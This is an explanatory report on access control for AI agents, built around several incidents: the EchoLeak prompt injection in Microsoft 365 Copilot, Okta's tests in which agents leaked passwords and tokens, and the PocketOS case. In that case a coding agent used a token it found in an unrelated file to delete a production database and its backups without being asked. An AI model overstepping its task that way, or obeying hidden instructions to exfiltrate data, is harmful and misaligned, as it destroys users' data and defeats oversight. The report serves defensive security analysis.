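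### How Copilot answers a question

Suppose an employee asks Copilot which delivery date her company agreed with a supplier. In its documentation for administrators, Microsoft describes roughly the following steps:

1. She types the question in one of the office applications, where she has already signed in.
2. Copilot searches the mail, chats and documents that she has permission to open. It does this through Microsoft Graph, the interface by which programs reach data in Microsoft 365.
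3. Copilot adds the passages it finds to her question and sends everything to a language model.
4. The model writes an answer, and Copilot shows it to her in the application.

Copilot can search only the company data that the signed-in employee has the right to see, so a colleague in another department may get a different answer to the same question. The company's rules about second factors and approved devices also apply. Microsoft calls this limit the "user identity-based access boundary" in its training material.

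The boundary applies in step 2. In step 3 the model receives the question and the passages as one text, in which a sentence from a stranger's email may appear next to a sentence from a confidential contract. A prompt injection can take effect at this step (Microsoft, 2025).

### The flaw and its repair

To exploit EchoLeak, an attacker would have sent an employee an innocent-looking email with hidden instructions for Copilot. Once Copilot had retrieved the email, it would have followed the instructions, collected sensitive information from the employee's other material and produced output that passed that information to the attacker. According to Cybersecurity Dive, everything Copilot could access was potentially at risk, including chat histories, Teams conversations and documents in OneDrive and SharePoint.

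Aim called this the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent, according to Goldman's *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (2025). The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything in it, but she probably did have to use Copilot. Goldman's article describes Copilot scanning mail in the background, but Microsoft says a search begins when the user enters a prompt.

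Microsoft rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database, which NIST runs, rated it 7.5 (high). GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, lists both ratings and their assumptions. Under both ratings, the attacker needs no account and no action from the user, and the loss of confidentiality is high. Microsoft also assumed that the attacker could alter some data and that the damage extends beyond the component with the flaw, and NIST assumed neither. The damage extends beyond that component only if Copilot and the mailbox are considered separate systems.

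Aim's researchers spent about three months working out how Copilot functions internally and reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft attempted a first fix in April and found further problems around the flaw in May. Aim waited for a complete fix before publishing on 11 June. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder and chief technology officer, told Goldman that five months was very long for such a repair. He attributed the delay partly to the flaw's novelty, because it took time to involve the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so customers did not have to install the fix.

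Outsiders know little about what the repair changed. Microsoft's public description in the CVE record is a single sentence about "Ai command injection" that lets an unauthorized attacker disclose information over a network. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), which uses EchoLeak as a case study, lists what investigators would need to judge the patch and the remaining risk, including documentation and change logs for Copilot's defences against prompt injection. It also leaves open whether Copilot failed to recognize that the hidden commands came from outside or recognized this and followed them anyway. A repair that marks outside text more clearly would help only in the first case.

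No customer is known to have lost data through EchoLeak. Microsoft told Goldman that its customers were unaffected, and it reported no exploitation in the wild in its advisory, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Three days after the disclosure, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency recorded "none" under exploitation. Gruss, whose company stood to gain from a dramatic story, told Cybersecurity Dive that there was no evidence of any targeted customer, although Copilot's default configuration had left most organizations at risk until recently. These statements are hardly independent, because Microsoft runs the service and is best placed to search for traces of an attack.

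On 7 May 2026 Microsoft published *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), an advisory for a different Copilot flaw, under the same title it had used for EchoLeak. The two flaws do not necessarily have the same cause.

### The right to read and the right to send

An EchoLeak attack would have passed every access check between the outsider's email and the leak.

| Stage | What the system checks | Why the attack passes |
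|---|---|---|
| The email arrives | Whether the message looks like spam, phishing or malware | It needs no malware and no phishing, and outsiders may write to employees |
| The employee uses Copilot | Her sign-in, second factor and device | She is who she claims to be |
| Copilot searches | Whether she may read each item | She may |
| The output carries data away | Whether the output matches a known attack | Nothing checks whether the recipient may have the data |

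Copilot did have protections in the last stage, and Gruss said that Microsoft had tried and failed to block the attack at several points along the chain. Filters like these estimate whether something looks hostile, so an attacker can keep rewording it until it passes. An access check would have tested whether the outsider was allowed to receive the document, which doesn't depend on the wording.

Copilot was a confused deputy, but unlike Hardy's compiler, which had a licence that its user lacked, it had no rights beyond the employee's. This follows the usual advice that a program should never be able to do more than the person it works for. The advice did not prevent the attack because the employee and the attacker were both in effect giving Copilot instructions, and only the employee had the rights. Aim's name for this class of flaw, "LLM scope violation", can mislead because Copilot read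 only what its permissions allowed, though it did so on the attacker's behalf.

In their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) argue that an agent's work needs a separate authorization decision at each point where information passes from one party to another. In their example, an assistant preparing a report needs one permission to read the approved records, another to share the draft with an agent that reviews it, and a third to deliver the result to a named recipient. It needs a further permission to send the records to an outside service for processing. Access to a document, they write, need not include authority to transmit it. They also distinguish information that may influence an agent's decisions from information that grants authority. For example, Copilot can take a delivery date from a supplier's email, but the email cannot entitle the supplier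 to the contract.

Companies rarely separate permission to read from permission to send for their staff. An employee who can read a contract can usually forward it too, and the company relies on her judgement and on the consequences she would face. This arrangement fails when a model treats a stranger's sentence as her request, because she never gets to judge whether the contract should be sent.

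The two rights can differ even without an attacker. Channel Agent, an assistant for group channels in Teams, checks the rights of the person who asks a question but not those of everyone else in the channel. Microsoft says the agent may therefore summarize a document for colleagues who cannot open it. The agent warns the person who asks, and administrators can turn the agent off.

In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, the programmer and writer Simon Willison identifies three conditions for leaks of this kind (Willison). The system has access to private data, it takes in content that an attacker can influence, and it can send data out. Removing any one of them prevents the leak. A workplace assistant is of little use without private data, and a mailbox needs to accept outside mail, so the ability to send data out is usually the easiest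 of the three to remove.

Some of Microsoft's defences are probabilistic, meaning that they make an attack less likely to succeed. For instance, Copilot's developers can mark outside text so that the model tells it apart from the user's request, and a separate classifier looks for injections. Other defences are deterministic and hold whatever the model does. For example, after the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported one way for data to leave, Microsoft blocked it and then closed similar ones. Copilot can also draft a message in Outlook, but the user has to approve and send it. Microsoft's guidance to other developers starts from the assumption that some injections will succeed.

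Once a route for leaking data is blocked, it stays blocked, but new product features can add other routes. For example, a tool that lets an assistant post to a public website could also leak data, and blocking it from posting would make it useless. Requiring user approval protects against such leaks as long as the user reads what she approves, though Microsoft concedes that it makes the product less convenient. Researchers are also testing systems that track where each piece of data may go.

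### Files that were hard to find

Copilot can show employees files they shouldn't see even when nobody attacks it. Many companies have files that far too many employees can open, a problem called oversharing. A manager may share a folder with the whole company because it is quicker than listing names, or a project site may stay open to everyone years after the project ended. Such files did little harm while they were hard to find, but Copilot can find them for any employee who has access.

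Copilot makes overshared files easy to find. Microsoft says the semantic index it builds for Copilot's users finds material by meaning as well as by exact words. An employee who asks what people in her team earn can get an answer from a spreadsheet called "Q3 planning v2 final" that she already had permission to open but didn't know existed. Microsoft accurately says that Copilot surfaces only data that a user has permission to view, but this does not protect a company whose permissions are wrong.

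Oversharing also makes an attack like EchoLeak easier. Suppose a company has 4,000 employees with Copilot, and only six people in the personnel department should be able to open a salary file. If the permissions are right, an attacker who wants the file has to manipulate the assistant of one of those six. If the file is open to everyone, the attacker can target any of the 4,000 assistants and doesn't need to know who works in personnel.

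Microsoft's guidance on oversharing gives no figures for how common it is. A company can check its own sites with SharePoint's data access governance reports, which identify those that may be overshared or contain sensitive material.

### What Microsoft's remedies leave open

Most of the remedies Microsoft offers reduce what Copilot can find or use, which would limit the damage from a successful injection but not prevent one.

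| Remedy | What it does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity label with encryption | Stops Copilot from summarizing a file that its user may view but not copy from | Files without a label, and labels whose settings allow copying |
| Data loss prevention rule | Stops Copilot from summarizing files with the labels an administrator chooses | Files without a label, and answers from Channel Agent |
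| Restricted SharePoint Search | Limits Copilot and company-wide search to SharePoint sites on a list | Overshared files on the listed sites, as well as mail and chats |
| Restricted Content Discovery | Hides chosen sites from Copilot and company-wide search | The permissions themselves, so users can still open the files |
| Restricted access control | Lets only members of one group open a site, whatever links or rights others had before | The assistants of the group's members |
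| Access reports | Point out sites that may be overshared | The repair, which somebody still has to make |

A sensitivity label marks a document or message with a level such as confidential, and it can also encrypt the content and limit what readers may do with it. Microsoft's rights system has long separated viewing from copying and forwarding. For example, the recipient of an email marked "Do Not Forward" can read it but not forward, print or copy it. Copilot checks whether the user has the right to copy, which Microsoft calls EXTRACT. If a user may view a file but not copy from it, Copilot will give her a link to the file but no summary.

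Withholding the right to copy comes closer than the other remedies to separating reading from sending, but it also prevents Copilot from producing legitimate summaries for that user. If the company grants the right, the label places no limit on where an answer may go. The preselected permission level for a new encrypting label includes the right to copy, so a company that accepts the defaults encrypts its files but leaves them fully available to Copilot. The person who encrypts a file always keeps that right. The finance director's assistant can therefore summarize files she has locked against everyone else, and an outsider can send her a malicious email too.

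Microsoft documents several further gaps:

- A label on a Teams team or a SharePoint site does not pass to the items in it, so Copilot may summarize messages from a confidential team without showing any label.
- Copilot does not recognize the labels that protect Teams meetings and chats.
- Copilot Chat ignores labels and encryption on data that comes from external sources through plugins or connectors.
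- In Microsoft's Edge browser, Copilot can use encrypted content from the open tab even if the user lacks the right to copy it, unless the company has data loss prevention in place there.

In early 2026, Microsoft announced in *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (Microsoft, 2026) that its data loss prevention rules for Copilot would be extended to cover labelled files wherever they are stored, including on a user's own computer.

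Labels also depend on Microsoft's code working. According to TechInformed, customers reported from 21 January 2026 that Copilot was processing emails with a confidential label, which it should have excluded, and Microsoft began to roll out a fix in early February. Customers could not prevent this through their settings, because the error was in the software that was supposed to apply them.

Restricted SharePoint Search is off by default, and Microsoft describes it as a temporary measure while a company reviews its permissions. The review is the lasting fix, because correct permissions protect a file from curious colleagues as well as from misled assistants. It is probably also slow, judging by Verizon's figures for cloud accounts. Meanwhile, a company can slow the growth of overly broad access by making links to specific people the default for sharing and hiding the option to share a file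 with all staff.

### Browser agents and the logged-in session

Copilot reaches a company's data through an interface that applies access rules. A browser agent, an AI agent that operates websites through its user's browser, doesn't use such an interface. It opens pages, clicks buttons and fills in forms as she would. When she signs in to a website, the site gives her browser a session cookie, a small piece of data that the browser attaches to every later request to show that she has signed in. The browser attaches the same cookie to requests that result from the agent's clicks.

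The agent therefore has no grant of its own. The user sees no consent page, no scope limits the agent's access, and the site cannot revoke that access without signing the user out. The agent can do anything the user can do on every site where they are signed in, which usually includes changing records as well as reading them. Browsers also prevent one website's code from reading another's pages, so a malicious site can't read an open mailbox. An agent that reads both pages can carry information from one to the other, and a prompt injection on the malicious page can contain instructions to do so.

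Token, a security company, advises customers to give each agent its own identity, access that fits its job and a record of actions separate from any person's. *We Built An Agent That Broke All of Our Security Rules* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes how Token's own agent, Rehearsal, met none of these requirements by default. Rehearsal answers questions about Token's platform by opening pages, setting filters and filling in forms in the user's browser tab. It ran in the user's session with her rights, and Token's server could not tell its clicks from hers.

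Token then restricted the agent. Rehearsal cannot save anything without the user's approval, does not fill in fields for secrets and treats dashboards as read-only. The application dims and locks while the agent is working, and Token records every action, including blocked ones. The article is a vendor's account of its own product and reports neither an attack nor a measurement of how well the limits work. Token acknowledges that they work only because it wrote both the agent and the application. Rehearsal tells the server when it is in control, but an outside agent in a customer database or a cloud console does not.

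Browser makers have added some limits. Google's Chrome asks for approval before its agent makes payments or sends mass emails, and it restricts the agent to the sites a task requires, which makes it harder for an untrusted page to reach an open mailbox through the agent. Microsoft lets administrators allow agentic browsing site by site and pauses the agent before it enters passwords or card numbers. According to Token, neither company describes a way for the browser to signal to a website that an agent is browsing.

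Two draft standards address parts of this. WebMCP, which Google and Microsoft are writing, lets a website offer an agent defined actions and mark each as read-only or consequential, so the agent doesn't have to guess what a button does. The actions still run in the user's session with all her rights. Web Bot Auth lets an agent sign its requests so that a website can verify which agent sent them, but the draft does not cover delegation, so the signature does not identify the user the agent is working for.

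## One token that allowed too much: the PocketOS deletion

Outsiders caused or could have caused the failures described so far, but the one at PocketOS involved no attacker. PocketOS is a small company whose software car rental businesses use for bookings, payments and customer records. An AI coding agent deleted the company's live database using a genuine company token, and Railway, which hosted the database, carried out the request as it would have for the founder himself. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026.

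### The deletion

The founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, published his account on X about a day later. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing routine work in the staging environment, a copy of the system in which developers try out changes. Developers call the live system production. According to Crane, the following happened:

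1. The agent met a credential mismatch, meaning that a password or key was not the one the other system expected.
2. It decided to solve the problem by deleting a Railway volume, the storage area that holds a database's files.
3. It looked for a token that would let it do this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses for the company's services.
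4. It sent one request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs control the service. Railway deleted the production volume and its backups within nine seconds.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on the company's blog. The accounts agree on the main events but are based on different evidence.

| | Crane | Railway | The agent's own explanation |
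|---|---|---|---|
| The token | Made for domain changes, found in an unrelated file | Long-lived, stored on the user's machine, valid for the whole account | Not mentioned in the published text |
| The request | One call with no confirmation | Authenticated, and handled like any script's request | A destructive action nobody had asked for |
| The reason | The agent's own initiative, to "fix" the mismatch | The agent misjudged what its task required | A guess that the deletion would affect only staging |
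| The backups | Deleted with the volume | Looked unavailable after the deletion | Not mentioned in the published text |

Railway runs the API, so it is well placed to confirm the request and the token's rights, and what it confirmed reflects poorly on the company. It has less direct knowledge of why the agent acted, so that part of its post probably relies on what Crane had published.

The third column is the weakest evidence. Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume and published the reply as a "confession". A language model asked to explain an earlier action writes a plausible account from the text in its context, and it cannot look up the computation that led to the action. The reply may be right about things a session log would show, such as whether the agent opened Railway's documentation first, but it cannot establish that the agent took the volume for a staging volume.

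The agent also wrote that it had violated every principle it was given. However, the longest rule it quoted forbids destructive commands in git, which programmers use to track changes to source code, so that rule did not cover deleting a volume at a hosting provider. Crane is still right that written instructions to a model are only advice. Neither Cursor nor Anthropic had commented when Railway's post appeared, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

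### How long the data was missing

Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* and the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), whose summary is labeled "AI generated", both report a 30-hour outage. The number seems to come from Crane's post, but it means something else there. He wrote that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

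PocketOS was already running again by then. It had restored a three-month-old backup, so its customers could work, but the reservations and customer accounts created since then were missing. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

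Railway later recovered the recent data, according to a message from Crane dated 27 April and reproduced by Tom's Hardware. The complete outage therefore lasted less than 30 hours, though nobody has published its exact length. The last three months of data were missing for two to three days. TechRadar's *'It took 9 seconds'* says that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, helped restore the data within an hour, which appears to be counted from when he stepped in.

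Abdelwahab writes that Railway keeps off-site "disaster backups" for every customer, including those who have not set up backups. He does not say outright that the recovered data came from them, but that is the most likely explanation.

### Where the permissions failed

Crane made the token for one small job, but it covered every operation in the account. Railway does offer narrower tokens, so he overstates the problem when he complains that every Railway token is "effectively root", with unlimited rights. Abdelwahab replies that the right scope existed but that the page for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. This is only partly convincing, because the tokens that Railway's *Public API* describes differ more in where they work than in which operations they allow.

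| Type of token | Where it works | Would it have prevented the deletion? |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Everything the user can reach | No, this was the type the agent found |
| Workspace | One workspace, which can hold several projects | No, if the database was in that workspace |
| Project | One environment of one project | Yes, if made for staging; probably not, if made for production |
| OAuth | Whatever the user approved for an outside application | Depends on the scopes |

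Web addresses for customers normally belong to the production system, so a careful developer would have made a project token for production. Nothing in Railway's description suggests that such a token could change domains but not delete volumes. Crane's narrower complaint, that he could not limit a token to one kind of operation, is correct for the three types of token that a user creates in the dashboard.

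Railway lets customers keep staging and production in separate environments, and PocketOS had done so. This did not protect the database because the agent could reach a token that worked in both. A test environment is safe for experiments only if no credential available there works in production. This is hard to guarantee on a developer's own computer, where an agent can often read the same files as the developer. When critics said that PocketOS had given the agent too much access, Crane answered, "Didn't give it access, it found it," according to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*. But an agent that can search the disk effectively has access to any credential it can find there.

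The same token could delete both the data and its volume backups. Crane quotes Railway's documentation as saying that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Such backups help when someone damages a table by mistake, but they don't protect against anyone who can delete the volume. A credential that can delete data should not also be able to delete the backups. Railway's disaster backups apparently met this condition, since the data could still be recovered after the agent's request.

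Finally, Railway's API deleted the volume immediately and irreversibly, without asking for confirmation, whereas a volume deleted in the dashboard remained recoverable for 48 hours. A confirmation prompt would break many of the unattended scripts that use an API. Crane wants confirmations that an agent cannot complete by itself, and he suggests typing the volume's name or approving the deletion by text message or email. An agent can type a name as easily as a person can, but an approval sent to another device would work as long as the agent cannot reach that device.

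### What Railway changed

Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), published on 1 May, announced that volumes deleted through the API would also remain recoverable for 48 hours. Railway delayed the deletion of the backups too. It promised to review how users choose a token, and Abdelwahab admits that this work is unfinished.

The delay would have saved PocketOS's data if someone had noticed the deletion within two days. But it does not narrow any token's permissions. Anyone with an account token can still do everything the account holder may do through the API, including changing settings and deployments.

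Railway also points agents towards other routes. Its own assistant prepares destructive changes for the user to review. Its MCP server issues short-lived tokens, leaves no token on the disk, lets the user choose which projects an agent can reach and offers a fixed set of tools. Abdelwahab concludes that an agent using the server cannot "go rogue", which is too strong. The fixed set limits what an agent can do, but the agent can still pick the wrong tool. These routes also don't help if an old account token is still in a file.

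### Valid credentials and unwanted actions

Railway's checks gave the correct result, since Crane was entitled to delete his own database. But Railway could not tell from the request whether he wanted to delete it, because it contained a token and a volume identifier, exactly what a legitimate script would have sent.

Two papers describe this limit for different kinds of credential. A static API key cannot be tied to the purpose of a task, the person behind it or a time limit, according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026). Identifying the user correctly does not help much, because the agent can still exceed what she asked for. *AI Identity* (2026) makes a similar point about OAuth, whose checks do not stop an agent from using its rights on the wrong target. That paper is concerned with attackers, as in Hardy's story of the compiler, but the PocketOS agent went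 wrong without anyone deceiving it. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended least privilege mainly for this kind of accident.

People also make such mistakes with valid credentials. Abdelwahab argues that people usually know why they are running a command and stop to ask for help when something goes wrong, while an agent tends to continue. He argues from experience and gives no figures. In July 2026, according to OpenAI, its agents broke into systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a security test.

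Some services now let customers set lower limits for agents than for users. Snowflake's *Restricted Session Scope for agents (General availability)* (2026) describes a ceiling that an administrator can attach to an account or to particular users. While an agent is active, it may do only what both the ceiling and the user's roles permit. An employee could keep the right to delete tables while her agent could only read them. The ceiling works only if the service knows that an agent is acting, so Railway could not have applied one to PocketOS, where the agent's request looked like any other.

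### Okta's tests of agents that hold credentials

Four days after the deletion, Okta published tests of what agents do with the secrets they can read. In *Phishing the agent*, Kirk and Daly (2026) tested OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and often control through a chat service. They ran it on several language models and tried social engineering (manipulating the agent in conversation) and direct and indirect prompt injection. The work took several months, according to SC Media.

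The results varied with the model and the situation:

- An agent on a small model without the usual safety training had to fill in an enquiry form on a mock website for pies. It put all its stored credentials into the email field, including passwords and a GitHub token, although nobody had asked for them.
- An agent on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in the role of a helpdesk administrator, passed a Wi-Fi password to a tester posing as an attacker. The computer's user had earlier given it lasting permission to read such entries.
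- An agent on Claude Sonnet 4.6 took part in a test in which the attacker had already taken over the user's chat account. It avoided showing an OAuth token in the chat, but after several further requests the token reached the chat anyway.
- Another agent handed over the refresh token of a test mailbox when asked, then warned that this was unsafe and recommended revoking it.

Models also refused, and those built on Claude often noticed suspicious requests and became more careful as a conversation went on. One agent became so cautious that it would not explain how it stored a session token until the testers pointed out that the information was public.

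Kirk and Daly report individual episodes and give no success rates, so the tests show that such leaks can happen but not how often. Several set-ups also favoured the attacker, who controlled the chat account, while the agent had access to the whole computer. In IT Brew's *How Okta exposed open source AI agents’ security flaws*, Kirk said that anyone trying to trick an agent has to work "long and slow". Okta sells a product for managing agents' identities and advertises it in the middle of Kirk and Daly's article, which concludes that companies need to manage those identities.

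Kirk and Daly's practical advice does not depend on Okta's interest, however. They recommend controlling what an agent can reach, because it cannot reveal a secret it never received. Nobody had to trick the PocketOS agent, because the token was in a file it could read.

### Credential brokers

A credential broker puts this advice into practice. It is a separate service that holds the secret, while the agent can only ask it to perform an operation. If PocketOS had used one for its domain changes, it would have worked like this:

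1. Crane stores the Railway token in the broker, deletes every other copy and lists the permitted operations, which are adding a domain and removing one.
2. The agent asks the broker to add a certain domain to the booking service.
3. The broker checks which agent is asking and whether the operation is on the list.
4. It attaches the token, sends the request to Railway and returns the result to the agent.
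5. It records the request, the decision and the agent's identity.

A request to delete a volume would fail at step 3. The list of operations is essential. TRM Labs, which analyses blockchain transactions, describes a broker that lets the agent send requests as usual with a placeholder for the key, then swaps in the real key as each request leaves. This keeps the key secret, but without a list of operations such a broker would also have attached Crane's token to the deletion.

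Railway's API makes the list harder to enforce because it accepts every operation at a single address. A filter that looks only at addresses could not distinguish a request to create a domain from one to delete a volume, so the broker would have to read the content of each request. Hartman (2026), in *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)*, lists this as a weakness of the design, since the broker must understand the format of every service it works with. His text is an individual proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, not a standard.

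If the service supports it, Hartman prefers that the broker instead use the long-lived secret to obtain a token with narrow permissions that expires within seconds or minutes. The agent then calls the service directly with that token. This avoids sending all traffic through one machine, and the large cloud providers already issue such tokens. The agentgateway project (2026), which builds gateways for agents, objects that the agent still briefly holds a reusable secret.

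The PocketOS case provides a different reason for agentgateway's preference. The deletion took nine seconds, so a token that expired after a minute would not have stopped it. Preventing it would have required narrower permissions, and Hartman notes that a short-lived token's permissions can be only as narrow as the service allows. If the service cannot limit tokens to certain operations, the broker has to enforce those limits by handling each request itself.

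Hartman would separate the component that approves requests from the one that holds the secrets, so that an intruder who controls one does not also control the other. The agent must state a reason for each request, such as "fix credential mismatch", but the broker keeps it for later investigation and ignores it when deciding whether to approve the request.

*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a related design, in which the broker runs on the same machine as the agent and gives it permission to perform particular actions, in the spirit of Hardy's capabilities. The paper presents a prototype and a plan for testing it. *Credential Brokering for AI Agents, Explained*, by Infisical, which makes a broker itself, lists Anthropic, Vercel, Cloudflare and LangChain among the companies that keep credentials away from agents in this way. General practice seems to lag, since a survey, *The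 Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), finds that agent systems still handle secrets ad hoc.

### What a broker cannot prevent

A broker protects a service only if the agent has no other way to reach it. DataRobot's *Credentials should never reach the model* warns that general network access makes the broker optional. If PocketOS had installed a broker but left the old token in its file, the agent could have found the token and called Railway directly. PocketOS would also have had to remove the token and allow the agent to connect only to the broker.

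An agent can still make mistakes within its permitted operations. If it is allowed to remove domains, it can remove the wrong one and take a customer's booking site offline. If it is allowed to read a mailbox, an email like the one in EchoLeak can mislead it. Policies that check the details of each tool call can restrict the agent further, but someone has to specify in advance which domain or message belongs to the task.

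A broker also concentrates secrets in one place, as Drift did with its customers' tokens. To show why agents need brokers, Hartman cites LiteLLM, a gateway that holds companies' keys for many AI providers. In March 2026 attackers put a credential-stealing program into LiteLLM's software packages. The example also counts against brokers, because they hold many keys too. To reduce this risk, Hartman would keep the long-lived secrets in protected hardware and erase the working copy after each use. A broker failure also stops every agent that depends on it.

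For dangerous operations, Hartman wants a person to approve the request with a second factor. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes something similar for agents with keys held in hardware, including approval of single actions from another device. People who receive many requests start approving them without reading, so Hartman limits how many an agent may send and occasionally presents a harmless request as suspicious to check that approvers are paying attention. The content of the message also matters, because the PocketOS agent's request named the volume only by a string of letters and digits, and an approver who saw nothing else could not have known that it held the production database.

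## Generated applications whose only guard is the database

The token that the PocketOS agent found was supposed to be secret, but many applications that AI tools write give every visitor a database key on purpose. These applications are safe only if the database limits what the holder of that key can read and change. People often build them by "vibe coding", which means describing the software in ordinary language and letting an AI tool write it.

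### A public key in the browser

In an older web application, the user's browser sends requests to the company's server, which holds the database password and controls which records are sent back. Generated applications often have no such server. Their code runs in the browser and sends requests straight to a hosted database, commonly one from Supabase, a company that hosts the open-source database PostgreSQL. Supabase gives each table its own web address, and the application's code contains a public key that identifies the project each request is for.

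The visitor controls everything that runs in the browser. With the browser's developer tools, she can read the key and edit a copied request. If the page shows only her own orders because its code requests only those, she can delete that condition and request everyone's. A hidden button or a role check in the browser does not prevent this. Supabase intends the key to be public, so the boundary has to be row-level security, database rules that set which users may read or change each record.

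### Two users and a table of notes

Suppose a small application stores notes for two users, Anna and Ben. The table has three rows.

| id | owner | body |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anna | Dentist on Tuesday |
| 2 | Anna | Draft of my resignation letter |
| 3 | Ben | Door code 4471 |

The developer turns on row-level security and adds one rule:

```sql
alter table notes enable row level security;

create policy "owners read their notes"
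on notes for select
using (owner_id = auth.uid());
```

The function `auth.uid()` returns the identifier of the signed-in user. When Anna signs in, Supabase gives her browser a signed access token, which the browser sends with each request along with the public key. Supabase checks the token, and PostgreSQL then tests the condition on every row before returning that row. Pluto Security's *CVE-2025-48757* recommends the same rule for a table of user profiles.

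Four parties now send the same query, `select id, body from notes;`.

| Who sends it | With the owner rule | With row-level security off |
|---|---|---|
| Anna, signed in | Notes 1 and 2 | Notes 1, 2 and 3 |
| Ben, signed in | Note 3 | Notes 1, 2 and 3 |
| A visitor with only the public key | Nothing | Notes 1, 2 and 3 |
| A program with the service key | Notes 1, 2 and 3 | Notes 1, 2 and 3 |

The rule stops Anna from getting Ben's door code, however she rewrites the query. Without it, anyone who has opened the site can read all three notes.

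The last row of the table concerns a second key, the secret service key that Supabase issues for trusted programs such as a nightly backup. Requests with this key skip the row-level rules, so a tool that puts it into browser code exposes the whole database table even if the rules are correct.

The rule above covers only reading. While row-level security is on, PostgreSQL refuses any operation that has no rule, so Anna cannot yet save a new note. The developer has to add a rule for saving, and it has to check the owner too, or Anna could save notes under Ben's name.

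These mistakes are hard to see from inside the application. If the page requests only Anna's notes, her screen looks the same whether or not the database has a rule.

### Missing rules in Lovable's applications

Lovable is a platform that generates web applications from a user's description. On 20 March 2025, Matt Palmer, who worked for Lovable's competitor Replit, examined Linkable, a site built with Lovable that turned LinkedIn profiles into websites. He changed one request and received the email addresses of about 500 users.

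To learn how common this was, Palmer and a colleague wrote a script that opened the home page of each project in Lovable's public showcase, recorded the page's requests to outside services, and repeated those requests, asking for all the data. *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025) reports 303 exposed addresses in 170 of 1,645 projects (10.3%).

That share is only a rough estimate of how many were unsafe. The script did not look behind any login, so it probably missed many exposed tables, but some tables, such as price lists, are supposed to be public. Palmer's examples also include functions that hand out API keys, and table rules do not directly control those functions.

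According to Palmer, Lovable first denied the problem on social media, then deleted its posts. It confirmed receiving his report on 24 March but did not reply further. On 14 April an engineer at the software company Palantir independently published the same flaw after extracting home addresses, personal debts and API keys. Palmer then told Lovable he would publish in 45 days. Ten days later Lovable released a security scanner, which Palmer says checked only whether a table had any rule at all.

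Palmer tested Linkable again on 24 May. Row-level security now appeared to limit requests from signed-in users. But when he removed the sign-in token from his request, the database treated him as an anonymous visitor and let him read and write freely. He added a record marked as paid, which bypassed the site's payment step. Palmer says that a Lovable employee maintained the site. He worked for a competitor and so had an interest in the story, but he published the inserted record, and the Palantir engineer had found the general flaw independently.

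He published the flaw as CVE-2025-48757 on 29 May. It has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, and Lovable disputes it. The entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), includes the company's objection that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting the data in their own application.

The objection has some merit, because only the customer knows who should see which data. But Lovable's tool sets up the database, and many customers choose it because they could not do that themselves. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) describes this as a mismatch between responsibility and capability. Palmer wrote that Lovable had neither notified users nor meaningfully fixed the problem by the time he published. A better generator would not by itself correct the rules in applications already online.

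### Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post and comment. Its founder said publicly that he had not written any of its code. In late January 2026, researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, browsed the site as ordinary visitors and within minutes found a Supabase address and public key in its JavaScript. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that the key was harmless in itself, but the database had no row-level rules, so the key gave access to every table.

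About 4.75 million records were exposed. They included:

- 1.5 million API tokens, each of which let its holder post and send messages as one of the agents;
- 35,000 email addresses, most of them from a list of people who had signed up early for another product;
- 4,060 private conversations between agents, some containing OpenAI API keys.

The tables also showed that the 1.5 million registered agents belonged to only about 17,000 human owners.

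Wiz contacted the maintainer at 21:48 UTC on 31 January and described the flaw 18 minutes later. The first fix, at 23:29, closed the tables of agents, owners and administrators. The second, at 00:13, covered messages and votes. Visitors could still change any post, as Wiz showed by editing a live one, until the third fix at 00:44. Wiz then found more open tables, including the one with most of the email addresses, and the maintainer closed these by 01:00.

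Wiz attributes the exposure to a single configuration setting, but the repair was more complicated because PostgreSQL applies row-level security table by table, and read and write access must be secured separately. The first fix protected the most obviously secret data but still let attackers change posts. This was arguably as dangerous as exposing the secrets, because thousands of agents read the posts and an attacker could have added a prompt injection to any popular one.

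Wiz sells tools that find such mistakes, but others support its account. The security researcher Jameson O'Reilly discovered the same misconfiguration independently, and the news site 404 Media reported his finding. Wiz has not published evidence showing whether anyone else copied the data first.

### How common the problem is

The scans since then vary widely in quality. Symbiotic Security's *We Scanned 1,072 Vibe Coded Apps, 98% Had Security Flaws!* (2026) covers applications that AI tools built on Supabase. The 98% is nearly meaningless for this question because it includes 1,046 sites that lack a certain web header, which is a minor weakness. The scan also counts the public key in the browser as a serious flaw on 308 sites, although Symbiotic writes that the key is public by design.

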